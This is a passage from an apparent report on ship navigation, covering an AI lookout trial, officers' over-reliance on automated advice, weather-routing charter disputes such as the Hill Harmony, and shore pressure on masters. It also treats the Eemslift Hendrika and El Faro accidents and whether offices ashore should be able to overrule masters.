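Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies ships, has tested an AI lookout on a working voyage. Computer Weekly's *Lloyds Register evaluates AI-based nautical navigation* describes the trial of Orca AI's SeaPod, which uses day and thermal cameras and software to identify objects and estimate their distance. A feeder container ship carried it 828 nautical miles from Gioia Tauro in Italy to Malta via Montenegro, through the busy Strait of Messina. An assessor on board gave feedback on its performance and usability, and the trial checked the system against established navigation references.

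The evaluation combined the crew's feedback with two standard measures of detection:

Precision = real objects reported ÷ all objects reported

Recall = real objects reported ÷ all real objects present

Both describe only the system, not the officer. Suppose that, of 200 objects, the system finds 190 (a recall of 95%) and an officer working alone finds 180.

| Who is looking | Objects missed |
|---|---|
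| Officer without the system | 20 |
| System, plus an officer who keeps a full lookout | 1 |
| System, plus an officer who looks only at what it reports | 10 |

The middle row assumes that the officer would find 90% of the objects the system misses. The real figure would probably be lower, because a low grey boat is hard to spot both on camera and by eye. The system's recall is 95% in both of the last two rows, but the officer who defers to it misses ten times as many objects as the officer in the middle row. That officer still misses fewer than one without the system, so the system can improve safety even when the officer defers to it. Most of the remaining danger comes from the objects the system detects worst.

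Crew feedback also cannot measure how much officers defer to the AI, because an officer who has stopped checking doesn't know which boats he or she missed. Researchers could measure this in a simulator by removing an object from the AI display, leaving it visible through the window and on the radar, and timing how long the officer takes to report it. The question already matters in practice, since Orca AI says more than 1,200 vessels use its technology.

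### Do explanations help?

Designers often respond to worries about trust by adding explanations of the software's advice. Zhang and colleagues found that explanations improve understanding more consistently than they improve trust, and that extra layers of information do not reliably improve situation awareness. They also cite a warning that most guidelines on transparency and trust are based on subjective experience rather than empirical tests.

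An explanation can raise trust without improving judgement because it usually draws on the same data as the advice. In the earlier example of a ship heading north with another crossing from starboard, the program recommends the 30-degree turn because the ship must give way and the turn will raise the CPA to 2.6 miles. Both reasons are correct, and they make the officer more confident. But they do not help the officer tell a safe turn from a dangerous one, because the program would give the same reasons if the sensors had missed a small fibreglass boat on the new course.

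Explanations are more useful when the mistake is in the reasoning. If the program's explanation for holding course is that the other vessel must give way, an officer who can see that the vessel is trawling will recognise the error at once.

Average performance can hide the harm from wrong advice. In an invented example, an officer receives 100 recommendations, 90 right and ten wrong.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
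|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 72 | 81 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 4 | 7 |
| Correct decisions in total | 78 | 84 |

Explanations raise the officer's total score because most of the advice is right, but they also nearly double the number of bad recommendations the officer follows. This would look like a success if a study reported only trust or total score, so studies need to report separately how often officers follow bad advice and how often they reject good advice.

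*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) uses a more demanding kind of explanation, which compares the proposed manoeuvre with alternatives. This could help officers, who may spot a weak comparison more easily than a weak reason. In an early user study, four experienced mariners gave feedback on usefulness and preference. The simulated vessels were modelled on a highly manoeuvrable eight-metre boat, and there was no risk of grounding. The program also had every other vessel's exact position, so the test left out sensor errors, which are the mistakes an explanation is least likely to expose.

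### Other remedies

Displays can also show how uncertain the advice is. Zhang and colleagues describe confidence levels, coloured risk zones and bars that show the remaining safety margin. Many of the proposed displays are still concepts or simulations, so their effect on decisions at sea is largely unknown. In principle, an officer warned that the radar track is poor knows where to check. But a program cannot estimate its uncertainty about a boat that none of its sensors has detected, and a high confidence figure could discourage the officer from looking for it.

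Giving officers a second source of evidence may help more. Zhang and colleagues compared radar alone with radar plus a camera view in a simulator experiment. With the camera, the operator chose a more cautious manoeuvre, slowing down before turning sharply. In another set of simulator experiments, spoken prompts improved novices' awareness and decisions. Both results suggest that it helps to direct attention to the sea and the traffic as well as to the program's reasoning, but neither shows that people reject more bad advice.

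Another approach is to have officers commit to a judgement before they see the advice. Jirak, Maes and colleagues built this step into their survey design. They cite research by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which was not specific to ships and found that interventions of this general kind can reduce over-reliance on AI. The later Antwerp survey followed the same order, but it had no comparison group that saw the advice first. The method suits voyage planning best. A master can mark a preferred route around a storm before opening the routing service's file, and then has to explain any difference between the two routes. There may be no time for this in a close encounter. A person who has committed to a bad plan may also cling to it.

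Drills could give officers practice in disagreeing with machine advice. In *A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill*, Tsipursky proposes an exercise in which an AI tool gives a reassuring summary and the instructor then supplies a conflicting observation from a separate source. Trainees have to state the summary's claims, which observations would confirm or contradict them, what remains unknown and when to call the master. He points out that Rule 5 of COLREG requires a lookout by sight and hearing as well as by all other appropriate means, so a summary on a screen cannot replace a lookout. The proposal is sensible, but he offers no trial results.

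Ordinary simulator training may not be enough to teach officers to recognise bad advice. In one survey that Zhang and colleagues cite, a quarter of participants were neutral or disagreed when asked whether training had helped them match their trust to a system's reliability. If the advice in a drill were always faulty, trainees could pass by rejecting everything. Instructors would need to mix good and bad recommendations without warning, count both bad advice accepted and good advice rejected as mistakes, and repeat the test some months later to see whether the skill had lasted.

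## How does advice from shore become pressure to comply?

Even when officers recognise bad advice, people ashore can deter them from rejecting it without forbidding them to do so. The pressure usually builds in steps. Staff ashore see that the ship has left the recommended track, someone records the deviation, and the master has to explain it. The record is then used in an appraisal or a claim under the charter, and the next master hears about it and stays on the track. No published study appears to follow one deviation through every step, so the sequence is partly an inference from contracts, court cases and seafarers' accounts.

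### From a detour to a record

Nick Chubb, a seafarer and technologist, writes in a Splash247 essay on the master's responsibility that ships often send passage plans ashore for approval. A monitoring station 4,000 miles away can then call the ship if it strays too far from the approved track. One reader, who had helped choose masters, replied that none of his companies had ever asked for a passage plan, so practice varies.

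Charterers had a right to the ship's records long before satellite tracking. Many dry-cargo ships trade under the New York Produce Exchange (NYPE) form, a standard hire contract whose 1946 edition is still used with amendments. Its clause 11, reprinted in *Conduct of Officers; Supercargo; Sailing Directions; Log; Ventilation of Cargo*, requires the captain to keep a full log and, on request, give the charterers copies showing course, distance and fuel consumption. Software now also compares the voyage automatically with the recommended route, in hours and dollars.

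That comparison can be unfair to a cautious master even if every figure in it is right. In the earlier invented example, a 250-mile detour cost $26,800 and cut the chance of $2 million of damage from 3% to 1%. Over 100 such detours, the extra cost is $2.68 million and expected damage falls by $4 million, so the detours are worth making. But only about two of them prevent damage, and nobody can tell which two. The other 98 look like wasted time and fuel. An office that judges each detour by its result will therefore criticise almost all of them, even though the policy is sound.

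Masters may follow a recommended route because someone orders them to, because someone threatens consequences if they don't, or because they expect trouble themselves. A lawyer can check an order against the contract, but a threat may never be put in writing. If the master complies without being asked, the record shows only that the ship followed the recommended track, just as it would if the master had agreed with the advice.

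### What a charterer can order

Under a time charter, the charterer hires the ship and crew for a period. Clause 8 of the NYPE form requires the captain to sail with the "utmost despatch" and places him under the charterer's orders "as regards employment", while the owner remains responsible for navigation. Employment roughly means the ship's commercial use, and navigation means handling it safely.

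UK P&I Club's *Hill Harmony* explains why the distinction between employment and navigation matters financially. Owners generally receive an indemnity for the consequences of obeying employment orders but bear the risks of navigation themselves. If the master wrongly refuses an employment order, the charterer claims against the owner. The master usually feels the pressure indirectly, through the company that decides whether to employ him again.

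### The Hill Harmony

The leading English case on this distinction concerned the *Hill Harmony*, a bulk carrier that made two loaded voyages from Vancouver to Japan in early 1994. The charterers took advice from Ocean Routes, a weather-routing service, and ordered the master to follow the great circle, the shortest route, which runs north across the Pacific. Both times he took the rhumb line instead, a longer southerly route on a constant compass course. None of the accounts of the case mentions AI.

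*Rhumb Line or Great Circle?* puts the difference at about 1,200 miles and 7.7 days on the first voyage, and 900 miles and four days on the second. According to *Navigation or Employment?*, the charterers claimed almost $90,000 for the extra time and fuel, or about $7,700 for each extra day. The ship had been hired out through a chain of companies. Each charterer avoided having to sue by deducting the cost from the hire it owed the company above it, which then had to claim the money back.

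The master explained that he had met heavy weather on the northern route the previous October. Steamship Mutual's *Time Charter* (2000) describes typhoons and substantial damage, but *Rhumb Line or Great Circle?* describes a sketchy statement that did not specify the damage. The arbitrators heard no oral evidence.

The case went through four tribunals, and the result changed twice.

| Tribunal | Winner | Main reasoning |
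|---|---|---|
| Arbitrators, by a majority | Charterers | The route was a matter of employment, and one bad voyage months earlier did not justify refusing it |
| High Court | Owners | Charterers decide where the ship goes, and the master decides how it gets there |
| Court of Appeal | Owners | A course chosen in good faith to avoid weather damage is a matter of navigation, even if the master chooses it in port |
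| House of Lords | Charterers | The choice of ocean route is a matter of employment unless safety or another overriding factor requires otherwise |

Steamship Mutual's *Time Charter* (2001) reproduces the main passages of the Lords' decision of December 2000. Lord Hobhouse reasoned that the choice of ocean route belongs to the charterer because it determines the ship's schedule and earnings. He also reasoned that the order added little, because the duty of utmost despatch already required the shortest route unless there was a good reason to take another. He did not accept a wish for calm water as a good reason, since ships are designed to sail safely in heavy weather. The owners also relied on a rule that excuses them from liability for a master's navigational errors, but he held that it did not cover a choice not to perform the contract.

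The Lords kept an exception for safety. A master may refuse an order that exposes the ship to a risk the owners have not agreed to bear, and in extreme situations he must. The owners lost because the arbitrators had found that this master had no rational justification for going south. The result might have been different if he had produced a forecast for those dates, or evidence that the ship was unusually vulnerable that winter.

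The Lords' decision is consistent with the SOLAS rule on who may stop a master from making a safety decision, because it settled only who pays for the master's choice of route. Nobody stopped the master of the *Hill Harmony* from going south, but the owners' side had to bear the cost because it could not justify his choice afterwards.

The arbitrators in the case heard that 360 ships had taken the northern route in three months. That is good evidence that the route was usual, but weaker evidence that it suited a particular hull and cargo. A routing company could now use software and records of thousands of voyages to produce such a comparison for almost any deviation. A master would then need to explain how his ship or his forecast differed from those of the other ships.

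New York arbitrators have differed somewhat on how far a master may depart from the charterer's choice of route. *Conduct of Officers* describes the *Andros Mentor* case of 1985, in which the master rejected the charterer's routing service and followed one hired by the owner, taking a route about 688 miles longer. The panel accepted that charterers may choose a routing service at their own expense, because they bear the risk of delay from bad weather. But it called the master "the sole judge" of the best and safest course. In another New York case, mentioned by the UK P&I Club, the arbitrators held that a master could not take a longer voyage against the charterer's orders.

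### Free to refuse, obliged to report

BIMCO, a shipping association that drafts standard contracts, responded to the *Hill Harmony* with a clause that owners and charterers can add to a time charter. Under the *Weather Routeing Clause for Time Charter Parties 2006*, the ship takes the customary route unless the charterers instruct otherwise. The master may deviate if he has reasonable grounds to believe that the route would compromise safe navigation. He does not have to follow the charterers' weather-routing information, but he must comply with the routing service's reporting procedure.

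The clause protects the master from having to treat every suggestion as an order. It also guarantees the service the data it needs to compare his voyage with its suggestion. The charterer can still order the ship to take the suggested route.

Charterers often choose the service as well. Skuld's *Speed and Consumption Claim* describes a contract that required the charterers to supply the master with an independent weather-routing service. The service may use independent methods, but the charterer is still its customer. An owner can hire a second service, as the owner of the *Andros Mentor* did, though the contract may already specify whose figures count.

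### How a benchmark becomes a claim

In most time charters, the owner also promises a speed and a rate of fuel consumption in good weather. In Skuld's example, the loaded ship was to make about 13 knots on about 33 tonnes of fuel oil a day, in winds up to force 4 on the Beaufort scale (a moderate breeze). West P&I explains that if the ship falls short, the charterer can deduct the cost of the extra time and fuel from the hire.

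Somebody has to decide which hours counted as good weather and how the ship performed in them. Weathernews, a routing company, offers a model clause under which good weather for 5% of the steaming time is enough to represent the whole voyage. The clause also requires owners and charterers to accept the company's audit reports as binding evidence of the weather and currents. The company that advises the master can therefore supply the evidence against the owner. Weathernews sells audits to both owners and charterers, so it has a commercial reason to appear fair to both, but it also has an interest in contracts that make its reports binding.

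A few hours of good weather can determine how a ship's performance is judged over a whole voyage. In a hypothetical passage of 5,000 nautical miles, the charter requires exactly 13 knots and 33 tonnes of fuel a day. The ship takes 400 hours, of which 20 count as good weather. In those 20 hours it averages 12.5 knots and burns 34 tonnes a day, and the contract applies that result to the whole passage.

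| Item | Promised | Calculated from the sample | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 16.03 days | 16.67 days | 0.64 days at $15,000, or about $9,600 |
| Fuel | 529 tonnes | 567 tonnes | 38 tonnes at $600, or about $22,700 |
| Total | | | about $32,300 |

Suppose the officers logged force 5 during those 20 hours but the audit report puts the wind at force 4. The claim fails under the ship's log, which shows no good weather to measure, but under the audit report the owner owes $32,300. The word "about" in a real contract would allow some tolerance, which might also defeat the claim.

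The shortfalls in this example, roughly 4% in speed and 3% in fuel, are smaller than the errors of some of the learned fuel models described earlier. If the parties used such a model to estimate what the ship should have burned, its error alone could produce a claim. The clauses here apply whether or not the routing company uses AI, but an owner may find it harder to challenge a learned model than a published formula.

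Good-weather warranties can also discourage masters from avoiding storms. Half a day lost in a storm on the recommended route is excused because storm hours fall outside the warranty, but if the ship loses the same time going around the storm, the owner may face a claim for failing to sail with the utmost despatch, unless the owner can show that the detour was necessary.

Arbitrators do not always accept a routing company's report as decisive. In Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *London Arbitration 23/21*, the charterers of a bulk carrier relied on one, and the issues included whether the report had any contractual status and how it had treated wave height. Jacques (2024), in *Speed and consumption claims and good weather conditions*, describes another London dispute, over a clause that defined wave height in two ways. Todd (2016) points out that custom-written additions to old forms often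 cause trouble. The 2015 NYPE form introduced a mechanism for resolving speed and performance claims, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The New York Produce Exchange Time Charter 2015*, but owners and charterers still use the 1946 form.

### Threats and silent compliance

The threat to a master's job can be explicit. CHIRP, a confidential safety-reporting programme, published an undated report, apparently from the early 2000s, about short-sea ships whose charters required them to berth starboard side to the quay whatever the wind, tide or current. Ships were damaged as a result. Masters who asked for extra tugs faced an "inquisition", and the charters allowed masters who disobeyed to be removed. The pressure in these cases came from people, and the report does not mention AI.

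Tony Goldsmith, a lawyer who commented for CHIRP, advised that a master need not berth that way if he considers it dangerous, even if the charter requires it. Time charterers can often ask for a change of officers, but the owner generally has to make the change only if the complaint is justified. Goldsmith acknowledged that this protection is weak because it depends on owners standing up for their masters, and an owner who refuses the charterer's terms may lose the business to a competitor.

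Chubb's essay describes an unspoken threat. He was on the bridge of a loaded tanker at the height of Somali piracy when somebody asked the captain to change the passage plan. The new route would save two days but take the ship through the high-risk area of the Gulf of Aden without security on board. The captain was told that the decision was his, and a written record of the exchange would show him freely exercising his authority. But Chubb understood the conversation to mean that the captain would lose his job at the next port if he refused, and the ship changed course.

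Kapoor describes a master who followed weather-routing advice through almost ten days of severe weather. Kapoor does not report that anyone warned the master about the cost of deviating, so the master seems to have complied without being threatened. The master had apparently come to treat the route as somebody else's decision.

Kapoor's story, published in May 2026, is an anecdote and weak evidence about routing advice. He does not name the routing service or mention AI. Other managers had avoided the ship, and he writes that its good paperwork hid its real condition, so poor maintenance may have contributed to the structural damage. It is also unclear how the ship would have fared on another route. Cyprus Mail retold the story from his essay, so it is not a second source.

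The anecdote fits the Cardiff University survey described earlier, in which many seafarers reported interference from shore. But that survey measured obstruction by people, so it does not show how many masters follow a recommended route because they expect trouble if they leave it. A routing company may present a high compliance rate as proof that masters trust its advice, when some of them are only avoiding an argument. And if few ships deviate, a system trained on past voyages will have few examples of what happens when they do.

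### Seaspan's use of bridge data

Managers can reasonably reply that somebody ashore should have been watching Kapoor's ship more closely. A crew alone at sea may get used to a bad practice or miss a danger that is obvious from outside. Despite his worries, Chubb does not doubt that shore monitoring makes ships safer. Advice from outside can also make a captain more cautious. SuperyachtNews' *CHIRP Report* describes a yacht captain who intended to sail into forecast waves of up to 3.5 metres and decided to seek shelter only after a pilot raised the matter a second time.

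In MarineLink's *Human Judgement Critical to Voyage Planning* (2026), Sofar Ocean, which sells routing, presents its routers as impartial intermediaries who can steady a decision when outside pressure threatens to take over. A reputation for impartiality helps a captain justify the longer route to the charterer when the router recommends it, but it also makes the captain's refusal harder to defend when the router recommends the shorter one.

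Seaspan, a container-ship company, has used data from an AI system to assess its captains. Torsten Pedersen, who now runs ship management for CMA CGM's own fleet, helped to expand Orca AI's watchkeeping system at Seaspan from small trials to 100 ships. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill*, his team used the data to monitor arrivals and departures, where mistakes have the worst consequences. They analysed how ships manoeuvred, gave captains feedback and recognised exceptional performance. Some risky patterns came from pilots' decisions, and the team used the data to discuss these with local pilots.

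The article reports "immediate safety improvements" but gives no figures. It quotes only Pedersen, who led the project, and the chief executive of Orca AI, which sells the system. The claim may well be true, since detailed feedback often helps skilled people. But if an office coaches captains after their worst arrivals, their next arrivals will tend to look better even if the coaching does nothing. Captains may also manoeuvre more carefully when they know the office is studying them. A convincing test would count close encounters per arrival before and after the feedback, and compare them with those of similar ships whose captains received none.

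Seaspan's approach is more useful to a captain than a simple alert that the ship has left its track, because it examines how he handled the ship. It also lets managers rank captains. They can use the data to identify the worst performers as well as the best, and the captains know this even if no one mentions dismissal.

### Separating coaching from punishment

A company that wants captains to learn from the data has to convince them that it will not use an honest mistake against them. The article on Seaspan describes no rules about this. The contracts and cases above suggest some arrangements, but none is backed by trial results.

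The company could give the recordings to an experienced captain who coaches but has no say in appraisals or contracts. It would need to define exceptions beforehand, such as falsified logs or reckless conduct, and decide who may invoke them. It could also keep coaching notes out of the reports it sends to charterers. It cannot promise complete secrecy, because charterers have a contractual right to the logs and a tribunal may require more evidence after a dispute.

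When masters leave a recommended route, they could record their reasons and the forecast they had at the time. Reviewers would then judge the decision by what the master knew rather than by whether the storm turned out to be mild. This record would also give the owner the evidence that was missing in the *Hill Harmony*. It should be short, because having to fill in a long form would itself penalize masters for deviating.

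Complaints from charterers need a separate procedure. Clause 9 of the NYPE form already outlines one, in which the charterers must give particulars and the owners investigate, changing the appointment only "if necessary". An owner could add that a deviation made on reasonable safety grounds is never a reason to remove the master.

Reviewers should also look at masters who kept to the recommended route. If they ask only about detours, masters learn that following the recommendation is safer for their careers. If a manager asked on the second day of heavy weather why a ship was still on its recommended route, masters would see that following the advice also needs a reason. Kapoor's master would have heard that question more than a week before the weather ended.

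## Should people ashore be able to overrule the master?

Commercial pressure usually pushes a master to keep to the schedule. In 2022 the Dutch Safety Board, an official accident investigator, proposed that companies should sometimes overrule the master and order a safer route. The proposal followed the near-loss of the cargo ship *Eemslift Hendrika* off Norway in April 2021.

### The *Eemslift Hendrika*

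The ship was 112 metres long, six years old and had a crew of 12. It carried yachts and a fishing boat on deck, and six azimuth thrusters (steerable propeller units), each weighing 50 to 60 tonnes, in the hold. The master joined at Rotterdam on 1 April and was due at Kolvereid, Norway, on 5 April, after a call at Bremerhaven.

The ship's co-owner was on board in Rotterdam. According to the ruling of the Maritime Disciplinary Court of the Netherlands (2022), he reminded the master, unasked, that he could go inland through the Norwegian fjords. The co-owner later recalled a forecast of worsening weather on Sunday and storms from Monday to Wednesday. He said the ship could have picked up pilots along the way and stayed in inland waters for all but about 15 miles. IMarEST's *Who exactly should command a ship…?* places the advice later, when the weather had begun to worsen, but the master told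 the court that the conversation was in Rotterdam.

So the advice came from a person rather than a program, and that person was not a professional forecaster. None of the accounts mentions AI. The ship had a weather-routing program, SPOS, but the master used it only to look at forecasts and never entered the route or the ship's data. He knew he could request weather routing through the company, but said this had never been done.

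Even without a route calculation, the forecasts gave enough warning of bad weather. WorldPorts' *OVV Incident report on the Eemslift Hendrika released* quotes the Board's finding that, before the ship left Bremerhaven, SPOS and NAVTEX (a service that sends warnings to ships as text) showed winds of force 8 to 9 on the route. NAVTEX later warned of force 10. On 5 April the wind blew at 34 to 40 knots, as forecast. The waves were slightly higher than forecast and grew from 7.5 metres to 10.8 metres during the day. WorldPorts concludes that the master made a justifiable decision but met unexpectedly bad conditions, which is hard to reconcile with the findings it quotes.

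The master had several reasons for staying at sea. *Dutch Safety Board report challenges onboard authority* (Linington, 2022) reports that he saw no immediate danger and was put off by the paperwork for a route with pilots. In court he said he had hoped to stay ahead of the storm, but lost time in Bremerhaven. He remembered an earlier visit to the coast when there was no pilot and he did not get permission to enter, and he did not ask again. He also felt that the operations department of Amasus, the ship's operator, was pressing him to arrive on time.

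The court found that last reason incomprehensible, because the co-owner had advised the master to take shelter. But the master had heard two messages from shore. The co-owner said he could go inland, while by the master's account the operations department had already given an arrival time to the port after Kolvereid. A company that wants a master to take shelter could first tell the next port that the ship will be late.

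On Sunday night the master slowed down and turned further out to sea. The first officer later tried to steer back towards the coast, IMarEST reports, but had to turn into the wind again. Three of the thrusters shifted and punctured water tanks, and between 120 and 300 cubic metres of water poured into the hold. The ship eventually listed to 45 degrees. A helicopter took eight of the crew off the ship at around noon on Monday. The last four, including the injured master, had to jump into the sea that evening to be rescued. The empty ship continued on autopilot, lost propulsion and drifted to within seven miles of the coast before a tug secured a line.

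The Board's main finding was that the crew had not lashed the thrusters according to the plan and had calculated the forces from inaccurate data. SWZ Maritime's *Dutch Safety Board* (2022) adds that the company knew a lot about securing thrusters but did not actively share it with the crew, and had no way to ensure that the crew followed the plan. Yet the crew had sent their stowage calculations to the office for approval, according to SWZ Maritime's *Securing heavy cargo on ships* (2024). People ashore had therefore already had one chance to prevent the accident.

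The master argued that properly lashed thrusters would have survived the storm. He may be right, but calmer water would also have put less strain on bad lashings. The Board found that he had pushed the margins of safe navigation by choosing the open sea. The court suspended his licence for eight weeks, two of them conditionally, although it accepted that he had been right to leave Bremerhaven.

### Advice, orders and responsibility

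The Board noted that neither the operator nor the owner had ever ordered the master to take a safer route. It accepted that the ISM Code gives the master final responsibility on board, but argued that this "does not mean that the captain cannot be obliged or instructed" to follow advice (quoted in Linington). In its view, the belief that a master cannot receive instructions dates from a time when ships at sea were on their own. Staff ashore now talk to crews regularly. The Board therefore recommended that Amasus use its power to impose instructions in exceptional situations where the crew and ship are, or are likely to be, in danger.

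Amasus declined the recommendation, replying that the law makes the master responsible for safety decisions, according to SWZ Maritime's *Amasus disregards Eemslift Hendrika recommendations* (2023). The Board answered that it was looking at the matter from the position of an owner or manager, who is responsible for the safety of the property. The Netherlands Shipmasters' Association told the Board that the recommendation had started discussions about how masters and companies could work together better.

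Nautilus, a seafarers' union, asked its members to respond. In *As shipmasters shoulder responsibility, they should have final authority*, Captain MacAulay (2022) objected that the Board had assumed the owner's advice would be sound. In his experience, owners are far more likely to propose something unsafe than masters are to ignore good advice. He also argued that anyone who makes someone follow an instruction must take responsibility for the consequences, but that the Board's proposal would leave that responsibility with the master.

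The wording of SOLAS favours the Board more than this reply suggests. If the office orders a ship into a storm and the master considers shelter necessary for safety, regulation 34-1 protects his refusal. If the office orders him to take shelter and he prefers the open sea to avoid the paperwork of taking a pilot, he can hardly call the open sea necessary for safety, so the rule does not protect his choice. But a master who believes the fjords are more dangerous than the storm, perhaps because he does not know the coast, is making a safety decision, which the rule protects even if he is wrong.

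The Board's position is harder to reconcile with the ISM Code. Paragraph 5.2 does not limit the master's overriding authority to necessary decisions, and choosing between shelter and the open sea in a storm is a safety decision. But authority can only be "overriding" if there is something to override, and MacAulay himself accepts that masters must follow the owner's instructions unless they are unsafe. The most natural reading is that the company may order a master to take shelter and he may refuse on safety grounds. If the Board meant that he must obey even when he thinks the order is unsafe, MacAulay is right that this conflicts with the Code.

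Even an order that the master could refuse might have changed the outcome, because he would have needed a safety reason, not paperwork, to refuse it. MacAulay's point about responsibility would then apply to the company. If the ship had run aground in a fjord, Amasus would have been responsible for choosing the route, and the master for how he handled the ship. The company avoided that risk by giving only advice, and the court then counted the advice against the master.

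### *El Faro*

The master of the American cargo ship *El Faro* rejected suggestions from his own officers. The ship left Jacksonville, Florida, for Puerto Rico on the evening of 29 September 2015 and sank in Hurricane Joaquin on the morning of 1 October. All 33 people on board died.

The master relied on a weather program, the Bon Voyage System (BVS), which plotted the storm and the ship's route on one screen. The NTSB's *Sinking of the US Cargo Vessel El Faro*, a digest by the US accident investigator, does not describe the program as AI. BVS files went only to the master's email address. When the supplier sent a file, its storm data was typically six hours behind other sources, and the data grew older until he downloaded it. A separate terminal on the bridge printed the National Hurricane Center's bulletins with little delay. Comparing each file with the bulletin it matched shows the age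 of the data he was viewing.

| Master downloads BVS file | Time of matching bulletin | Age of storm data |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September, 06:08 | 29 September, 16:51 | about 13 hours |
| 30 September, 17:47 | 30 September, 10:56 | about 7 hours |
| 1 October, 04:45 | 30 September, 16:54 | about 12 hours |
| 1 October, 06:09 | 30 September, 22:53 | about 7 hours |

The storm data in the 04:45 file matched a bulletin that gave sustained winds of 75 knots. Two minutes later, the bridge received a new bulletin giving 105 knots. The master said he was getting "conflicting reports as to where the center of the storm is".

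On the evening of 30 September, the third mate said that another source gave winds of 85 knots, not the 50 shown by BVS. He called the master twice and suggested a course further south. At 01:20 the second mate, who had just heard on satellite radio that the hurricane was strengthening, also called to suggest a more southerly route. The master kept to his plan despite both officers' suggestions. He had made two small course changes earlier, but they were not enough.

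The NTSB told the US Senate that the ship was receiving enough weather information for the master to make educated decisions. BVS could also have sent current updates, but nobody on board requested them. The Coast Guard's conclusions, reprinted by PassageMaker, put more weight on what the crew did not know. The master and deck officers did not know the BVS data were delayed, and the hurricane centre's forecasts later proved inaccurate. The bridge had better information, but the master preferred a convenient display without knowing how old its data were.

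A gCaptain forum thread, *The El Faro and Commercial Pressure*, reproduces the NTSB's conclusion that there was "no direct evidence" of company pressure on the El Faro's master over the schedule, but that "inherent pressure" could have influenced him. The NTSB reasoned that merely having a schedule can create pressure. The master rarely arrived late and may have been highly motivated to stay on time.

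### What the office could have done

The NTSB blamed the sinking on the master's failure to avoid the hurricane, and FreightWaves' *NTSB releases final report on El Faro investigation* reports that it also named poor oversight by the operator, TOTE, as a contributing factor. Contributors to the forum thread recall TOTE telling the Coast Guard's hearings that it left operating decisions to its ships. They also say it declined a service in which human weather routers would have monitored the ship and called it if necessary. One contributor doubts that the company even knew where its ships were. The claims are anonymous, but they fit the Coast Guard's finding that TOTE gave the crew inadequate support and oversight on the voyage.

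The NTSB's presentation *Sinking of Cargo Vessel El Faro* (2017) lists ways a company can help from shore: monitoring and contacting the ship, paying for weather routing, and supporting the master through discussion and a heavy-weather policy. A company can do all of this without giving the master an order. Somebody ashore with the latest bulletin could have told the El Faro's master that his storm information was half a day old.

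The office also had a chance to discuss the route with the master. He had used the Old Bahama Channel a month earlier to avoid another storm, and on this voyage he asked the office for permission to use it on the way back. Somebody could have asked why he did not want to use it on the way out, and assured him that he could arrive late.

The master might not have listened to advice from ashore, since he had already turned down suggestions from two of his officers. In that case only an order would have changed his course, and it would have had to come early. On the afternoon of 30 September the ship was still close to another channel that might have taken it out of the storm's path. By 06:13 the next morning it had lost propulsion.

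### Fleet operations centres

Some cruise lines already watch their ships this closely. The *Costa Concordia* sank in 2012 after leaving its planned route. The following year, Carnival Corporation, whose brands include Costa, set up a department to reduce maritime risk. Cruise Industry News' *Fleet Operations Centers* (2018) describes the three centres that followed in Hamburg, Seattle and the Miami area, which together monitor more than 100 ships around the clock.

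Their software, Neptune, tracks 28 measures of navigational safety on each ship, according to CLIA Alaska's *Carnival opens Fleet Operations Center Seattle*. Dayton Daily News' *How does Carnival track its cruise ships?* reports that the watch team gets an alert if a ship leaves its planned route, and an alarm if safety could be affected. These descriptions refer to data analysis rather than AI. The people watching for danger can also see on the display how a late departure will affect provisions, fuel and passengers' travel plans.

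After an alarm sounds ashore, the team there still has to call the bridge. gCaptain's *Carnival Corp opens Seattle Fleet Operations Center* quotes a Carnival statement that calls the centres "an additional layer of support". That suggests they advise captains, but it leaves open when the team must call and whether it may order a captain to turn. The company would need to settle both points in advance, because arguing about authority during an alarm uses up time.

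A centre can also do less when the ship is close to danger. A ship that turns towards rocks half a mile away at 15 knots will reach them in two minutes. In that time the team has to notice the alarm, rule out a harmless reason for the turn, contact the bridge and persuade somebody to act. If the danger is a hurricane a day ahead, the team has time to check several forecasts and talk to the master more than once.

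### A one-way veto

A company could give a shore centre a one-way veto, which would let it stop a risky plan but not choose another. For example, the centre could tell a master not to cross a storm's path, and the master would decide whether to wait, shelter or go around. Under full shore control, the centre would choose the route and the master would carry it out.

In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 voyage plans are dangerous. The master recognises 80% of the dangerous plans and wrongly rejects 2% of the safe ones. The office, which knows the ship less well, recognises 70% and wrongly rejects 4%. Their mistakes are independent of each other.

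| Who decides | Dangerous plans that go ahead | Safe plans stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Master alone | 10 | 19 |
| Office alone | 15 | 38 |
| Master, with a veto for the office | 3 | about 56 |

The veto does best on safety because a dangerous plan has to get past two people. It also causes the most unnecessary delays, which the company must be willing to pay for. The safety benefit depends on the two people judging independently. If both rely on the same program with the same outdated storm data, they will tend to miss the same dangers, and at worst the veto will stop none of the ten dangerous plans that the master missed.

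A veto also works much better before a voyage than during a storm, because a veto that leaves the master only one alternative is an order to take it. In Bremerhaven, the master of the *Eemslift Hendrika* could have changed his route or planned to shelter in Denmark or southern Norway. By Monday, the only alternative to staying at sea was to turn for the coast, which the first officer had tried without success.

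It can also be hard to tell which plan is riskier. In the forum thread, a former chief engineer recalls a captain who wanted to stop loading and leave port ahead of a hurricane. The office told him to carry on and promised a berth where the vessel could wait. Staying probably looked cautious, but the loaded vessel sat too deep for the port to let it stay. The office ordered it to sea, and the storm did more than $250,000 of damage. An office with a one-way veto could have made the same mistake by forbidding the captain to leave. Under SOLAS, a master who judged it necessary to leave could still have gone, so a veto on safety matters cannot be absolute.

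Masters might also start to assume, like Kapoor's master, that somebody ashore will step in if a plan is dangerous. That assumption would be more reasonable if a centre had a veto, so the centre would have to tell the master whether anyone had checked the plan.

Limits agreed in advance would make a veto less arbitrary. One mariner in the thread works under guidelines to avoid seas above 7 metres and winds above 50 knots, and says he will "never lose an argument with shoreside" as a result. On the *Eemslift Hendrika*'s worst day, the wind was below 50 knots, but the waves were above 7 metres from the morning. *El Faro*'s master expected winds of 40 to 45 knots and would have thought himself within the wind limit, although a bulletin on his bridge gave 75.

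## Who decides when a pilot is on board?

A pilot gives orders to the crew from the bridge, whereas an office ashore can only call the ship. The pilot usually takes over the conduct of navigation, which mariners call "the con" and which means giving the helm and engine orders. The master keeps command, which means responsibility for the ship and the final say on its safety.

### Command and conduct

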